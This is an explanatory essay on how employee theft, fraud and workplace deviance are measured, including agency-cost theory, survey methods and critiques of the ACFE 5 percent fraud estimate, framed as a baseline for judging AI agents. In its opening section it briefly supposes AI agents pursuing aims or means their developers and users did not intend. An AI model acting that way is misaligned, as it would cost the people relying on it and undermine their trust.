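# How much organizations lose to their own employees, and whether that is a fair standard for AI

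## What agency costs are and how employee misbehavior is measured

Employers lose money and working time when staff steal stock, pad expense claims, work slowly, skip shifts or let intruders into computer systems. Most organizations keep operating despite these losses. Economists study them as agency costs, which are the losses a principal (the party that delegates work) bears because its agent (the party that does the work) has interests of its own.

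The size of these losses also matters when deciding whether to use AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a company is considering having AI agents handle its purchasing. One manager worries about misalignment, meaning that an AI system may pursue aims or use means that its developers and users did not intend. Another replies that the company already tolerates losing a few percent to self-interested staff, so AI that is no worse should be acceptable. To test that reply, we need to know what the few percent covers, how it was estimated, what it is a percentage of, and how much the company spends to keep it that low.

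### The three parts of agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Their main example is an owner who runs a company and then sells some of its shares. While the owner holds all the shares, a dollar of company money spent on thicker carpets costs the owner a dollar. After selling 5 percent, the owner bears only 95 cents of that dollar and the new shareholders bear the rest, so the owner spends a little more on carpets. An employee with no shares is the extreme case, bearing none of the cost.

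Agency cost, in their definition, is the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and residual loss. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes pay schemes, budget limits and operating rules as well as watching people. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is what the principal still loses despite both, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

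Suppose a warehouse would earn its owner $200,000 a year if the manager did everything exactly as the owner wished. Without oversight, the manager takes long lunches and buys supplies from friends, which costs the owner $12,000. The owner then spends $3,000 on stock counts and an outside bookkeeper, the manager pays $500 for insurance that would compensate the owner for theft, and the loss from the manager's behavior falls to $4,000. The agency cost is $3,000 + $500 + $4,000 = $7,500. Another round of checks would cost $2,000 and save only $1,000, so the owner tolerates the remaining $4,000 loss.

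The statement that this warehouse "loses 2 percent to its manager" refers only to the $4,000, which leaves out nearly half of the agency cost. The figure also depends on both the manager and the controls, since the same manager would cost the warehouse three times as much without them.

Jensen and Meckling argue that an agency cost above zero does not prove waste. Calling it waste, they write, is like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. They make this argument on the condition that whoever sets up the relationship bears its whole cost and so has every reason to keep it down. That reason is weaker where the harm falls on customers or the public.

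They also confine their analysis to owners and top managers. They say agency costs arise at every level of an organization but are harder to analyze lower down, where contracts spell out less. Even at the top, they think the most important conflict is probably over effort rather than perks such as carpets. A manager with a smaller stake searches less hard for profitable new ventures, which leaves the firm worth much less than it could have been. Audits can't detect ventures that nobody looked for, so any total of measured losses probably omits a large item.

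### Sorting misbehavior by what is lost

Psychologists call much of the same conduct counterproductive work behavior, meaning voluntary acts by employees that harm the organization or the people in it. "Workplace deviance" is a near synonym, and a white paper from SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, uses the two interchangeably. The standard classification comes from Robinson and Bennett (1995), in *A Typology of Deviant Workplace Behaviors*, who divided such acts by severity (minor or serious) and by target (the organization or individuals). Litzky, Eddleston and Kidder (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Misguided*, give examples of the four categories that result:

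- Production deviance is minor and hits the organization: wasting resources, working slowly on purpose.
- Property deviance is serious and hits the organization: stealing products, padding expense accounts.
- Political deviance is minor and hits individuals: gossip, favoritism toward some customers or colleagues.
- Personal aggression is serious and hits individuals: harassment, verbal abuse, threats.

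The scheme has drawbacks as a guide to cost. "Minor" describes a single act, and Litzky and colleagues note that production deviance can be quite costly. They also class compromising company secrets as political deviance, alongside gossip, although a leaked secret may cost more than any theft from the stockroom. In a 2024 essay (abstract on the Academy of Management's discussion site), Robinson and Bennett write that they perhaps should have picked a different name for the subject and started from theory instead of data.

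The eleven categories in Gruys and Sackett's *Investigating the dimensionality of counterproductive work behavior* are closer to what an accountant would want, because they list theft, misuse of information, misuse of time and resources, and poor attendance separately. The categories were generally positively correlated in their sample of 343 university alumni. *A Person-centered Approach to Behaving Badly at Work* (Bigelow, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) found five classes of employees with distinct patterns of deviance in a sample of 553 people. Losses can therefore be sorted by type, but it would be a mistake to assume that a separate group of employees causes each type.

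For a baseline the useful division is by what the employer loses, because that largely decides how anyone can measure it.

| What the employer loses | Typical acts | Usual base for a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Money | False invoices, padded expense claims, kickbacks | Revenue or spending |
| Goods | Theft of stock, free meals for friends | Sales |
| Time | Slow work, overlong breaks, private use of the internet | Paid hours |
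| Presence | Absence without good reason | Scheduled days or shifts |
| Security | Leaked data, a password given to an impostor | Often none: cost per incident or per organization |

The last row fits the psychologists' definition badly. If a fraudster tricks an employee into giving away a password, the employee has harmed the employer without choosing to, but security reports still count the case as an insider incident, along with deliberate sabotage. Harassment and bullying have no row. They do serious harm, but hardly anyone states it as a share of revenue.

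### Five ways of measuring, and how each goes wrong

Detected cases give only a lower bound on employee misbehavior. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, estimated that it overpaid claimants £9.7 billion in 2023–24 because of fraud and error. It detected about £2 billion of that, according to the National Audit Office's *Estimating and reporting fraud and error in annual reports and accounts* (2025). These overpayments were not thefts by staff, but employees who steal have at least as much reason to hide it. Researchers use five methods to estimate what goes undetected.

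One way to measure employee misbehavior is to ask people who ought to know about it. The familiar claim that fraud takes five percent of revenue rests on expert opinion. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, tested opinion unusually directly in 477 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He asked 3,691 villagers how likely corruption in the project was and compared their answers with an engineering estimate of the missing money. The answers were only slightly informative. A 10 percent increase in missing money was associated with a rise of only 0.8 percent in the chance that a villager suspected any corruption. Villagers noticed inflated prices but overlooked inflated quantities, which accounted for most of the theft. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, even though there was less of it. Villagers are not auditors,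 and better-informed people may judge more accurately. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, describe a survey of journalists and politicians in India whose answers about candidates matched the official record well. Errors in opinion are hard to correct because they don't consistently run too high or too low, though people who deal with fraud for a living may overestimate it.

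Self-reports, in which employees describe their own conduct, probably understate misbehavior, since an honest answer can be embarrassing or dangerous. Even when Olken asked villagers about other people's corruption in the road project, 8.9 percent gave no answer, and many of them seemed uneasy about saying there was any. Self-reports can also be too high. Indonesian truck drivers reported about twice as much in bribes to police as observers in the cab saw them pay, and Olken and Pande suggest this is because trucking firms reimburse drivers according to the average bribe. Self-reports also rarely give amounts in money. The questionnaire in *Development of a measure of workplace deviance* (Bennett and Robinson, 2000) has 12 items on harm to the organization and 7 on harm to individuals. It produces a score, and converting that score to dollars requires an assumption about what each act costs.

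Auditing a random sample avoids relying on people's opinions or confessions. Under the International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework* (2025), auditors draw a representative sample of transactions, check each against independent evidence, decide on the balance of probabilities whether it was wrong, and scale the result up to all transactions. If 20 payments in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, the estimate is 2 percent of payments, give or take about 0.9 of a percentage point. Auditors can apply this method to payroll and procurement as easily as to benefits. It misses frauds hidden well enough to pass the check, and New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, in *Financial impacts*, accepts that some loss will always go undetected. Sampling also tends to miss rare, large cases. If one payment in 100,000 hides an enormous fraud, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance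 of including it.

However, the same audit can overstate dishonesty because it also counts honest mistakes. In the Forum's example, a grant applicant names one model of equipment, buys a cheaper one and says it was an accident. Investigating intent would cost more than it is worth, so the overpayment goes into a combined total for fraud and error. Where nobody has drawn a sample, officials estimate losses by analogy. The UK government assumes a loss of 0.5 to 5 percent on about £560 billion of unexamined spending and income, or roughly £3 billion to £28 billion. Many claims that an organization loses "a few percent" are based on evidence no stronger than this.

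Direct observation gives the cleanest data when it is possible. The observers in the truck cabs dressed as drivers' assistants, rode along on more than 300 trips and recorded over 6,000 illegal payments. They could see the payments because the police took the money openly. Most employees who steal do so secretly, and people behave better when they know someone is watching, so observation usually underestimates misbehavior. Computer logs are a cheap form of observation, but they can overstate how much working time employees waste. For example, software that records keystrokes will count a half-hour phone call with a customer as idle time.

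The accounting residual is the difference between what should have been there and what was found. One example is a retailer's shrinkage, the gap between the stock in the books and the stock on the shelves. Olken's figure for the roads is another. His engineers dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the resulting cost with what the village said it had spent. The difference averaged about 24 percent of the cost of the road.

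A residual tends to overstate theft because it includes every other cause of a gap between two numbers, such as sand blowing off trucks. To correct for this, Olken built four test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, measured how much material still went missing, and adjusted his estimate accordingly. Few residuals are corrected this way. Olken and Pande describe an early study of school grants in Uganda in which 87 percent of the money failed to reach the schools, but they note that if schools keep poor books, some of the money may have arrived without being recorded.

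### A percentage of what?

*The Financial Cost of Fraud* (2017), by Crowe, an accounting firm that sells counter-fraud services, puts average losses at 5.85 percent of expenditure. This includes losses from error as well as fraud, by outsiders as well as staff. Litzky and colleagues cite a similar number for something different: the average American business loses 6 percent of its revenue to fraud.

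The same loss can be a several times larger percentage of one base than of another. Suppose a company has $10 million in revenue and pays suppliers $6 million, which leaves $4 million of output (value added), of which $3 million goes to payroll. A loss of $150,000 is 1.5 percent of revenue, 3.75 percent of output or 5 percent of payroll. Adding percentages from different rows of the table above can therefore give a wrong total. If staff idle away 5 percent of paid hours and steal goods worth 1 percent of sales, the total loss is not 6 percent, because the two percentages have different bases. Valued at the wage, the idle hours cost $150,000 and the goods $100,000, which together make 2.5 percent of revenue or 6.25 percent of output. For a whole economy, output is the only suitable base, because adding up every firm's revenue counts the same flour again in the bread and the sandwich.

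A small percentage of a large total can be a lot of money. Olken and Pande cite an estimate that Saddam Hussein's regime took about $1.3 billion through underpriced oil under the United Nations Oil-for-Food program, or about 2 percent of oil sales.

Part of an employer's loss can be a transfer to the employee. When an employee steals a laptop worth $1,000 and sells it for $400, the employer loses $1,000 and the employee gains $400. Similarly, in Jensen and Meckling's model, the owner-manager's welfare falls by less than the residual loss because the owner-manager values the extra perquisites. Olken and Pande find that corruption often costs a lot in practice, for instance by making worthwhile public projects uneconomic, though in theory it might have no net cost if officials accept lower salaries because they expect to take bribes.

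Wasted work is different because nobody gains what the employer loses. If a bored machinist ruins a batch of parts, the steel and the hours are gone. Idling is somewhere in between, since the employee gets some rest, though it is probably worth less than the lost work. Theft also causes some waste, because dealing with it takes effort. *The Real Cost of Staff Fraud* (Button, Blackbourn and colleagues, 2013) adds the costs of investigation, staff suspension and internal discipline to the sum stolen. An employer deciding how much theft to put up with will count these costs plus the whole $1,000 for the laptop, while someone adding up losses for a country should count these costs plus $600.

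## Counting how many employees misbehave

Many of the best-known figures on employee misbehavior measure prevalence rather than money lost. Prevalence is the share of people (or of organizations) with at least one incident in a stated period. Researchers can measure it simply by asking, and the result is usually high because most employees will admit to something if the list of acts is long enough.

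### What employees admit

Researchers still cite an American survey from around 1980, described in *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations*, a 1983 report for the National Institute of Justice. The sociologists John Clark and Richard Hollinger mailed an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of staff at 16 retail chains, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers, and got 9,175 replies. The questions covered the past year at the respondent's current job.

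| Percent admitting the act in the past year | Retail | Hospitals | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any theft on the list | 35.1 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Most common theft | 28.9 (misusing the staff discount) | 27.3 (taking supplies) | 14.3 (taking raw materials) |
| Getting paid for hours not worked | 5.8 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Inflating business expenses | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Any production deviance on the list | 65.4 | 69.2 | 82.2 |
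| Taking a long lunch or break | 56.0 | 57.2 | 72.0 |
| Arriving late or leaving early | 32.3 | 29.0 | 44.1 |
| Using sick leave when not sick | 17.1 | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| Slow or sloppy work | 15.7 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Working under the influence of alcohol or drugs | 7.5 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

About a third of the whole sample admitted theft, and about 70 percent admitted production deviance. Misuse of the staff discount accounts for much of the theft figure for shops. Without it, the figure would fall from 35 percent to between 7 and 22 percent, depending on how many people admitted more than one of the other acts. Only 7 percent of shop staff said they had taken merchandise, and about 3 percent said they had taken money.

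Only 54 percent of the people sampled returned the questionnaire. Clark and Hollinger estimate an adjusted response rate of 65 to 70 percent, because many of those who didn't respond had already left their jobs. But the survey may still have missed some of the heaviest offenders, since young employees with short tenure admitted the most theft, and people who had just left were probably often young and new.

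An industry average is also a poor guide to a particular employer. Admitted theft was four times as high in some retail companies as in others. The surrounding city seemed to matter much less. Dallas–Fort Worth had nearly twice Cleveland's rate of reported larceny, but Clark and Hollinger found no significant difference in employee theft between the two.

Psychologists now more often use the deviance scale that Bennett and Robinson published in 2000. Fernández del Río, who validated it in Spain, calls it one of the most widely used measures of its kind. Its items on harm to the organization include dragging out work to get overtime, ignoring the boss's instructions and discussing confidential information with outsiders. Respondents rate how often they did each thing in the past year from 1 (never) to 7 (daily), with 2 meaning once a year.

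Bennett and Robinson report internal reliabilities of 0.81 for the organizational items and 0.78 for the interpersonal ones, where 1 would be perfect. People who score high on one item therefore tend to score high on the others in the same set. These figures don't show that people answered truthfully, and a person's average score is a poor guide to how often they misbehaved. Suppose one employee takes an overlong break every working day and does nothing else on the 12-item organizational scale, while another does six of the 12 things once each. Both average 1.5, although the first has about 250 incidents in the year and the second has six.

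### Randomized response

A promise of anonymity does not convince everyone. Randomized response offers protection that respondents can check for themselves, because chance decides which question each person answers and only that person knows the result. One common version works like this:

1. The researcher pairs a sensitive question ("Have you stolen from your employer in the past year?") with a harmless one whose answers follow a known pattern ("Was your mother born between January and June?").
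2. Each respondent privately uses a chance device that picks the sensitive question 70 percent of the time.
3. The respondent answers yes or no without revealing which question it was.
4. The researcher subtracts the yeses that the harmless question should have produced and divides the remainder by the share of people who got the sensitive one.

Suppose 1,000 employees take part and 360 answer yes. About 300 of them got the harmless question, and half of those, 150, should have said yes to it. The other 210 yeses came from the 700 people who got the sensitive question, so the estimate is 210/700, or 30 percent. As a formula, with *y* for the share answering yes, *q* for the chance of getting the sensitive question and *h* for the chance of a yes to the harmless one:

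estimate = (*y* − (1 − *q*) × *h*) / *q* = (0.36 − 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.30

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if everyone had answered the sensitive question directly and truthfully. Matching the direct survey's precision would take more than twice as many people.

In *Base Rate for Employee Theft*, Wimbush and Dalton (1997) applied randomized response to employees with access to cash, supplies, merchandise or goods that are easy to sell. They also used the unmatched count technique, which hides each person's answer in a total. Half the respondents see, say, five harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same five plus a statement about stealing. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.5, about half of the second group have stolen. Both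 techniques put the share of employees who had stolen above 50 percent, depending on how much theft counts as more than trivial. *Base Rates of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Atamanik-Dunphy, 2009) reports that Wimbush and Dalton's randomized response estimate was 59.2 percent, while an ordinary questionnaire gave 28.2 percent.

Some of the extra yeses may come from respondents who misunderstood the instructions, so the higher estimate doesn't show that half of all thieves lie on ordinary questionnaires. The method can also produce estimates that are far too low, as it did in Atamanik-Dunphy's own survey. She asked 492 students with work experience and 149 people from a national panel about 66 acts, telling them to mark a box if a coin landed heads or if they would do the act. On the ten theft items, the students should have marked half the boxes, or 2,460, because of heads alone. They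 marked only 2,260, which implies a theft rate below zero. Only 15 of the 66 acts had estimates above zero for the students, and only 7 did for the panel. Many people evidently got heads and left the box empty, perhaps because they didn't want to appear to confess.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, ran a stricter test because they had a measure of who had really misbehaved. Online workers privately predicted the roll of a die and collected $2 if they said they had been right. By chance, one player in six should be right, and the number of claimed wins above that implied that about 25 percent had cheated. The researchers later asked the players whether they had reported honestly. When asked directly, only about 10 percent of cheaters confessed. With randomized response of the kind in the worked example, the figure was 15 percent, but the difference could easily be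 due to chance.

Another variant, the crosswise model, did get more confessions. Respondents see a sensitive and a harmless question together and say only whether their two answers match. This method correctly identified nearly 30 percent of cheaters, but it also labeled about 11 percent of honest players as cheaters. None of the indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than asking directly.

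Lying about a $2 game is different from admitting theft to a stranger when one's job may be at stake, so these rates don't apply to workplaces, but they weaken the case for treating the highest estimate as the most accurate. Wimbush and Dalton's result is stronger than most because it rests on two different techniques, and someone who misunderstands a randomizing device may still be able to count statements on a list. However, it applies to people with easy access to things worth stealing and shouldn't be extended to the whole workforce.

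### The claim that 75 percent of employees steal

Insurers and security firms cite a higher figure. EMC Insurance (2016) attributes to the US Chamber of Commerce an estimate that 75 percent of employees steal at least once in their lifetime, and that half of those steal repeatedly. An EMC Insurance guide repeats the claim without the word "lifetime". MyAssetTag's *Employee theft is a sure thing, says CoC* also credits the Chamber but applies the statistic to a single year. PYMNTS's *Employees Steal $50 Billion From SMBs Every Year* credits the 75 percent figure to the data company Statistic Brain.

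These versions differ greatly. If 5 percent of employees, selected at random each time, stole each year, 75 percent would have stolen at least once after 27 years. So the lifetime version is compatible with an annual rate one-fifteenth of the one MyAssetTag gives.

The ASIS International Foundation, the research arm of an association of security professionals, gives better sources. It writes that as many as 75 percent of employees "have stolen or otherwise harmed their employer", and cites three works from 1983 to 1990. One is by Hollinger and Clark, whose survey supports a figure of about that size only if the words "or otherwise harmed" are included. About 70 percent of their respondents admitted production deviance, mostly long breaks and late arrivals, and adding anyone who admitted only theft would raise the total slightly. About a third admitted theft, which included misuse of the staff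 discount. The evidence therefore supports saying that roughly three in four employees break some rule at work in a year, but not that three in four steal.

### What colleagues and supervisors report

Researchers can ask employees about their colleagues' misconduct, which they have less reason to hide than their own. For *Employee Theft* (1993), Beck and Willis interviewed 277 staff in 55 stores of Dixons, a British electrical retailer, about their colleagues' involvement in crime. Colleagues see only part of what goes on, however. A supervisor may notice who comes in late but is unlikely to know who inflated an expense claim.

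Supervisors and coworkers seem to miss more misbehavior than employees hide. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Berry, Carpenter and Barratt found that employees admitted more counterproductive behavior than supervisors or coworkers attributed to them. Self-reports and ratings by others agreed moderately to strongly about who behaved worse, and the ratings by others added little to what self-reports already explained. Replacing self-reports with supervisors' ratings would therefore probably make the undercount worse.

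Asking people about workers in general gives a very different result, because they are guessing about strangers. *Tempted Work Forces* (Lydon, 1986) reports that 70 percent of about 1,000 workers thought most people take company products and equipment, but only 10 percent thought workers would take cash. In a 1989 survey by Slora, summarized by Atamanik-Dunphy, supermarket and fast-food staff believed the average employee stole more than they themselves did. Some no doubt understated their own thefts, but they may also have overestimated how much others stole.

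Surveys of employers measure how many firms have had a theft, rather than how many employees steal. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Surprising Survey*, the criminal justice researcher Jay Kennedy found that 64 percent of the small businesses he surveyed had experienced employee theft, and that only 16 percent of those had told the police. Police records would therefore miss most of the affected firms. But even if 64 percent of firms have had a theft, very few of their employees could have stolen. If each person in a firm of 50 independently has a 2 percent chance of stealing, the chance of at least one theft is also 64 percent.

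### Why prevalence says little about cost

The length of the period a survey asks about can greatly change a prevalence figure, even if behavior stays the same. In 1964 the Stanton Corporation, an honesty-testing firm, asked 25,000 job applicants whether they had stolen from a previous employer, and 12 percent said yes. *Thievery on the Inside* (Lary, 1988) reports that 32 percent of more than 100,000 applicants said yes in 1985. Those answers cover applicants' whole working lives, so they can't be compared with Clark and Hollinger's one-year figures. Job applicants also have an unusually strong reason to lie. The rise may mean that theft became more common, or that applicants became more willing to admit it.

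The threshold for what counts as misbehavior matters at least as much. In Slora's survey, 62 percent of fast-food workers admitted stealing cash or property, a category that included eating the food. In *The State of Workplace Theft in 2025*, a survey of 1,000 workers for the commercial website Business.com (Brooks 2025), two-thirds admitted to some kind of theft and 24 percent to padding their hours, but fewer than 1 percent to stealing money. Hollinger (2014) points out that surveys with very high rates often count taking office supplies and wasting time, such as on private internet use, as theft. He thinks pens, paper and even toilet paper disappear from workplaces about as often as they did when he and Clark did their research.

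Among professionals, too, the share who misbehave depends on what counts as misconduct. Roberts and St. John (2014), in *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, surveyed British academics in the biological sciences about five kinds of misconduct. Their estimates ranged from about 0 percent for making up data to over 68 percent for listing authors who shouldn't be on the paper. A fair summary could be that most of them commit misconduct, if undeserved authorship counts, or that almost none of them make up data.

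Even with a fixed period and a clear threshold, prevalence counts someone who stole once the same as someone who steals every day. Clark and Hollinger asked how often employees stole. They found that 6.6 percent of shop staff had taken merchandise in the year: 4.6 percent of all staff had done so one to three times, 1.3 percent four to twelve times, 0.5 percent about once a week and 0.2 percent almost daily. If those answers mean 2, 8, 50 and 250 thefts a year, 100 employees commit about 95 thefts a year, and the near-daily thieves commit 50 of those.

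In a sample of 3,567 people, 0.2 percent is about seven. If those seven were joking or ticked the wrong box, the estimated number of thefts would fall by more than half, while prevalence would fall only from 6.6 to 6.4 percent. Turning the number of thefts into money also requires the average value of what people took, because a single stolen television can cost a shop more than years of stolen candy.

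## Testing the claim that fraud takes five percent of revenue

The best-known estimate of what employee misbehavior costs comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body with more than 95,000 members. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), fraud examiners estimate that organizations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE applies this percentage to the world's 2024 output of $110.98 trillion to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion.

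The five percent estimate is an opinion, and it probably covers fraud by outsiders as well as by employees. Readers can easily mistake it for a measurement of what employees take because it appears in a report on occupational fraud, which means using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets.

### An opinion printed next to 2,402 cases

ACFE surveys its examiners about every two years. It asks them to describe a fraud they investigated and to estimate what fraud costs organizations in general. The 5 percent figure comes only from those estimates.

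For ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2014), examiners said what percentage of annual revenue they believed the typical organization loses to all types of fraud. The median answer was 5 percent. ACFE added that this figure was based on their collective opinion "rather than on any specific data or factual observations". ACFE's *2008 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud & Abuse* (2008) had similarly warned readers not to treat its estimate as a literal representation of the true cost.

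The case data come from actual investigations, but they don't measure the share of revenue lost to fraud. For the 2026 edition, ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. Each usable response describes the largest occupational fraud the examiner had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Losses totaled more than $3.4 billion. The median loss was $104,000, and a minority of very large cases pulled the average up to $1,457,000.

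Nobody could calculate the 5 percent from these cases. Calculating a loss rate requires data on all the frauds in a known group of organizations and that group's total revenue. ACFE has one fraud per examiner, chosen because it was large, and no count of the organizations without fraud. The recorded losses equal about 0.06 percent of the $5.5 trillion, and they come from 21 months of investigations rather than a year.

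The cases can't disprove the 5 percent either. At the average loss of $1,457,000, it would take about 3.8 million frauds a year to reach $5.5 trillion. ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020) puts the global workforce at more than 3.3 billion, so that would be one fraud for roughly every 870 workers, which doesn't sound impossible. But each examiner picked the largest case available, so the average loss across all frauds must be much smaller than $1,457,000. At $10,000 per fraud, the same total would take 550 million frauds a year, or one for every six workers.

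Some of the recorded losses also overstate what the employer lost. When a case involves falsified financial statements, as 6 percent did in 2026, ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss. A manager who invents $1 million of sales adds $1 million to the total, even if little or no money has left the company.

ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016) defends asking for opinions by arguing that nobody can collect loss data on undetected frauds, so experienced examiners are probably as good a source as any on the harm. The 2026 respondents had examined fraud for a median of 12 years, and 29 percent had investigated more than 20 cases in the past two years. An examiner who has seen how long a false supplier can stay on the books has some basis for guessing how many others remain undetected.

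Examiners spend their time on suspected frauds, which tells them little about how much revenue is not lost to fraud. Most of those surveyed in 2026 (59 percent) worked in-house for a single organization, so they had little basis for judging what is typical. People guessing a percentage also tend to choose a round number, and ACFE members may remember the figure their association last published.

### How the estimate has changed, and whose fraud it covers

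ACFE estimated that fraud took 6 percent of revenue in the first three editions of its report, published in 1996, 2002 and 2004. In 2004, that equaled about $660 billion for the United States. The estimate dropped to 5 percent in ACFE's *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud & Abuse* (2006) and rose to 7 percent, or $994 billion, in 2008. If the estimates had tracked real losses, the share of revenue lost to fraud would have grown by 40 percent in two years. The median loss in the cases that examiners submitted grew by only 10 percent, from $159,000 to $175,000.

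Up to 2008, ACFE's question was about the typical US organization. The 2010 edition was the first to include cases from other countries, and The Global Treasurer's *Organisations Lose 5% of Revenues to Fraud, Estimates ACFE* (2010) reports a worldwide estimate of 5 percent, or more than $2.9 trillion. The fall from 7 to 5 percent is not evidence that fraud declined, because ACFE was asking a different group of people about a different set of organizations.

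The examiners' estimate was 5 percent again in 2014, 2016 and 2020, in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), and in 2026. Between the 2016 and 2026 editions, the median loss per case fell from $150,000 to $104,000, and the median time before detection fell from 18 months to 12. Neither number measures total fraud, but it is odd that both fell by about a third while the estimate stayed the same. The projected worldwide loss nearly doubled between 2010 and 2026, from $2.9 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Since the percentage was the same in both years, the whole increase came from growth in the dollar value of world output.

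Whose fraud the examiners had in mind matters even more for a baseline of employee misbehavior. In 2014 ACFE asked about "all types of fraud", which would include fake invoices from strangers and false refund claims by customers. Other editions are less clear. In the 2006 and 2008 editions, the text describes an estimate of losses to fraud, but a caption beside it attributes the whole percentage to occupational fraud. In 2020 ACFE introduced the subject by saying that the damage done by dishonest employees could amount to trillions of dollars a year. The 2026 edition doesn't give the wording of the question.

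Journalists have sometimes wrongly treated the figure as covering only fraud by employees. Insurance Journal's *Fraud Report* (2014) ran under a headline about revenue "Lost to Internal Theft", although ACFE's question that year specified all types of fraud. Unless ACFE has since narrowed the question, the 5 percent is an opinion about fraud by anyone, and employees account for an unknown share of it.

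### What US public companies know they have lost

ACFE has also collected figures that come closer to measurement. *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), by ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, reports a March 2025 survey of both bodies' members and those of partner associations. Of the 1,049 responses, 396 were usable. Employees and board members gave their own company's revenue and its known losses from all forms of fraud. The median loss was 1.07 percent of revenue in 2023 and 1.06 percent in 2024.

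The same survey asked everyone to estimate what a typical US public company loses, including fraud that nobody detects. The median answer was 2.5 percent, half of ACFE's usual figure. Answers varied with the respondent's job:

- Board and audit committee members estimated 2 percent.
- Company employees estimated 3 percent.
- Outsiders such as consultants, external auditors and regulators estimated 4 percent.

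If the employees are right, and their own companies are typical, companies detect only about a third of their fraud losses. Employees may instead think other companies have a worse problem than their own, much as the shop and restaurant staff in Slora's survey thought the average employee stole more than they themselves did. ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration mention both explanations, but the data don't show which is right.

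They also point out that about half of internal frauds last more than a year before anyone finds them, so some frauds under way in 2023 and 2024 were missing from the known losses. This matters less if companies record losses when they discover them, because in a steady state the old frauds discovered each year roughly replace the new ones that remain hidden. Frauds that are never discovered are a bigger problem.

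Even the figure of about 1 percent has weaknesses. The respondents belonged to associations concerned with fraud, auditing or corporate governance, and those whose companies had suffered memorable frauds may have been more willing to take part. The figure also covers fraud by anyone, not only employees. Respondents rated three kinds of fraud by outsiders as most likely (cyberfraud, customer payment fraud and vendor fraud) and the three internal kinds as least likely (false accounts, bribery and corruption, and misappropriation of assets). These ratings don't show who takes the most money, but they give no reason to think that employees account for most of the 1 percent.

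### What a random sample of UK businesses reported

For the *Economic Crime Survey 2024*, commissioned by the UK's Home Office, Shah, Cleary and colleagues (2025) asked a random sample of 3,477 businesses with at least one employee about their own experience of fraud in the previous 12 months. The survey therefore didn't rely on volunteers or on opinions about other organizations. The researchers told businesses to mention only frauds they were certain of, but to include failed attempts. About 27 percent had experienced at least one fraud or attempted fraud, equivalent to 389,000 businesses nationwide.

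The mean cost to those businesses was £2,090 for the year, and the median was £120. The largest part of the mean was the money fraudsters took (£1,250), followed by staff time spent dealing with the fraud (£432). Multiplying the mean by the number of affected businesses gives about £0.8 billion, in line with Shah and colleagues' total of £812 million (margin of error £567 million to £1.06 billion). Fraudsters took £486 million of the £812 million directly, and the businesses later recovered more than half of that £486 million.

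*Non-financial business economy, UK (Annual Business Survey)* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) reports that UK businesses outside the financial sector had a turnover of £5,089 billion in 2024. If fraud took 5 percent of that, losses would be £254 billion, about 313 times the reported £812 million. The reported losses are 0.016 percent of turnover, or 16 pence in every £1,000. The turnover figure leaves out financial firms, but the survey behind the £812 million includes them. Adding their turnover would widen the gap.

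The UK figures also show a mistake in ACFE's worldwide projection. ACFE multiplies a percentage of revenue by world output, which is much smaller than total revenue. According to ONS, the same UK businesses added £1,725 billion in value, about a third of their turnover, so losing 5 percent of revenue would cost them nearly 15 percent of the value they add. If organizations everywhere lost 5 percent of their revenue, the world total would be far above $5.5 trillion.

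### Whether hidden fraud can explain the gap

The gap exists partly because the two figures measure different things. ACFE's examiners were guessing at all fraud, while the UK businesses could report only what they had noticed. The technical report on the UK survey, also titled *Economic Crime Survey 2024* (Home Office, 2025), warns that the £812 million is probably too low and gives several reasons, all of them sound. We can roughly estimate how much each could add.

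Undetected fraud is the most obvious explanation for the gap. It could account for the whole gap only if businesses noticed just £1 in every £313 they lose. The Department for Work and Pensions detected about a fifth of the benefit overpayments it estimated for 2023–24. If businesses detected fraud at the same rate, their true losses would be about £4 billion, or 0.08 percent of turnover. A small firm may well detect a smaller share than a government department does, especially if the thief is also the bookkeeper, but its detection rate would have to be less than one-sixtieth of the department's.

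Surveys also miss rare, enormous frauds. Suppose one business in 10,000 loses £10 million each year. Across the UK's 1.43 million businesses with employees, that would come to £1.43 billion, nearly twice the survey's total. Ipsos, the research company that ran the survey, asked about costs in a random half of the sample, or about 1,740 businesses. If every business were equally likely to be chosen, the chance of including even one of these victims would be only 16 percent. Ipsos sampled medium and large businesses at a higher rate, which improves the odds, but only 161 of the participants had 250 or more employees. So the survey could easily have missed more fraud than it found. Closing the whole gap with £10 million frauds, however, would take about 25,000 of them a year, or 70 a day.

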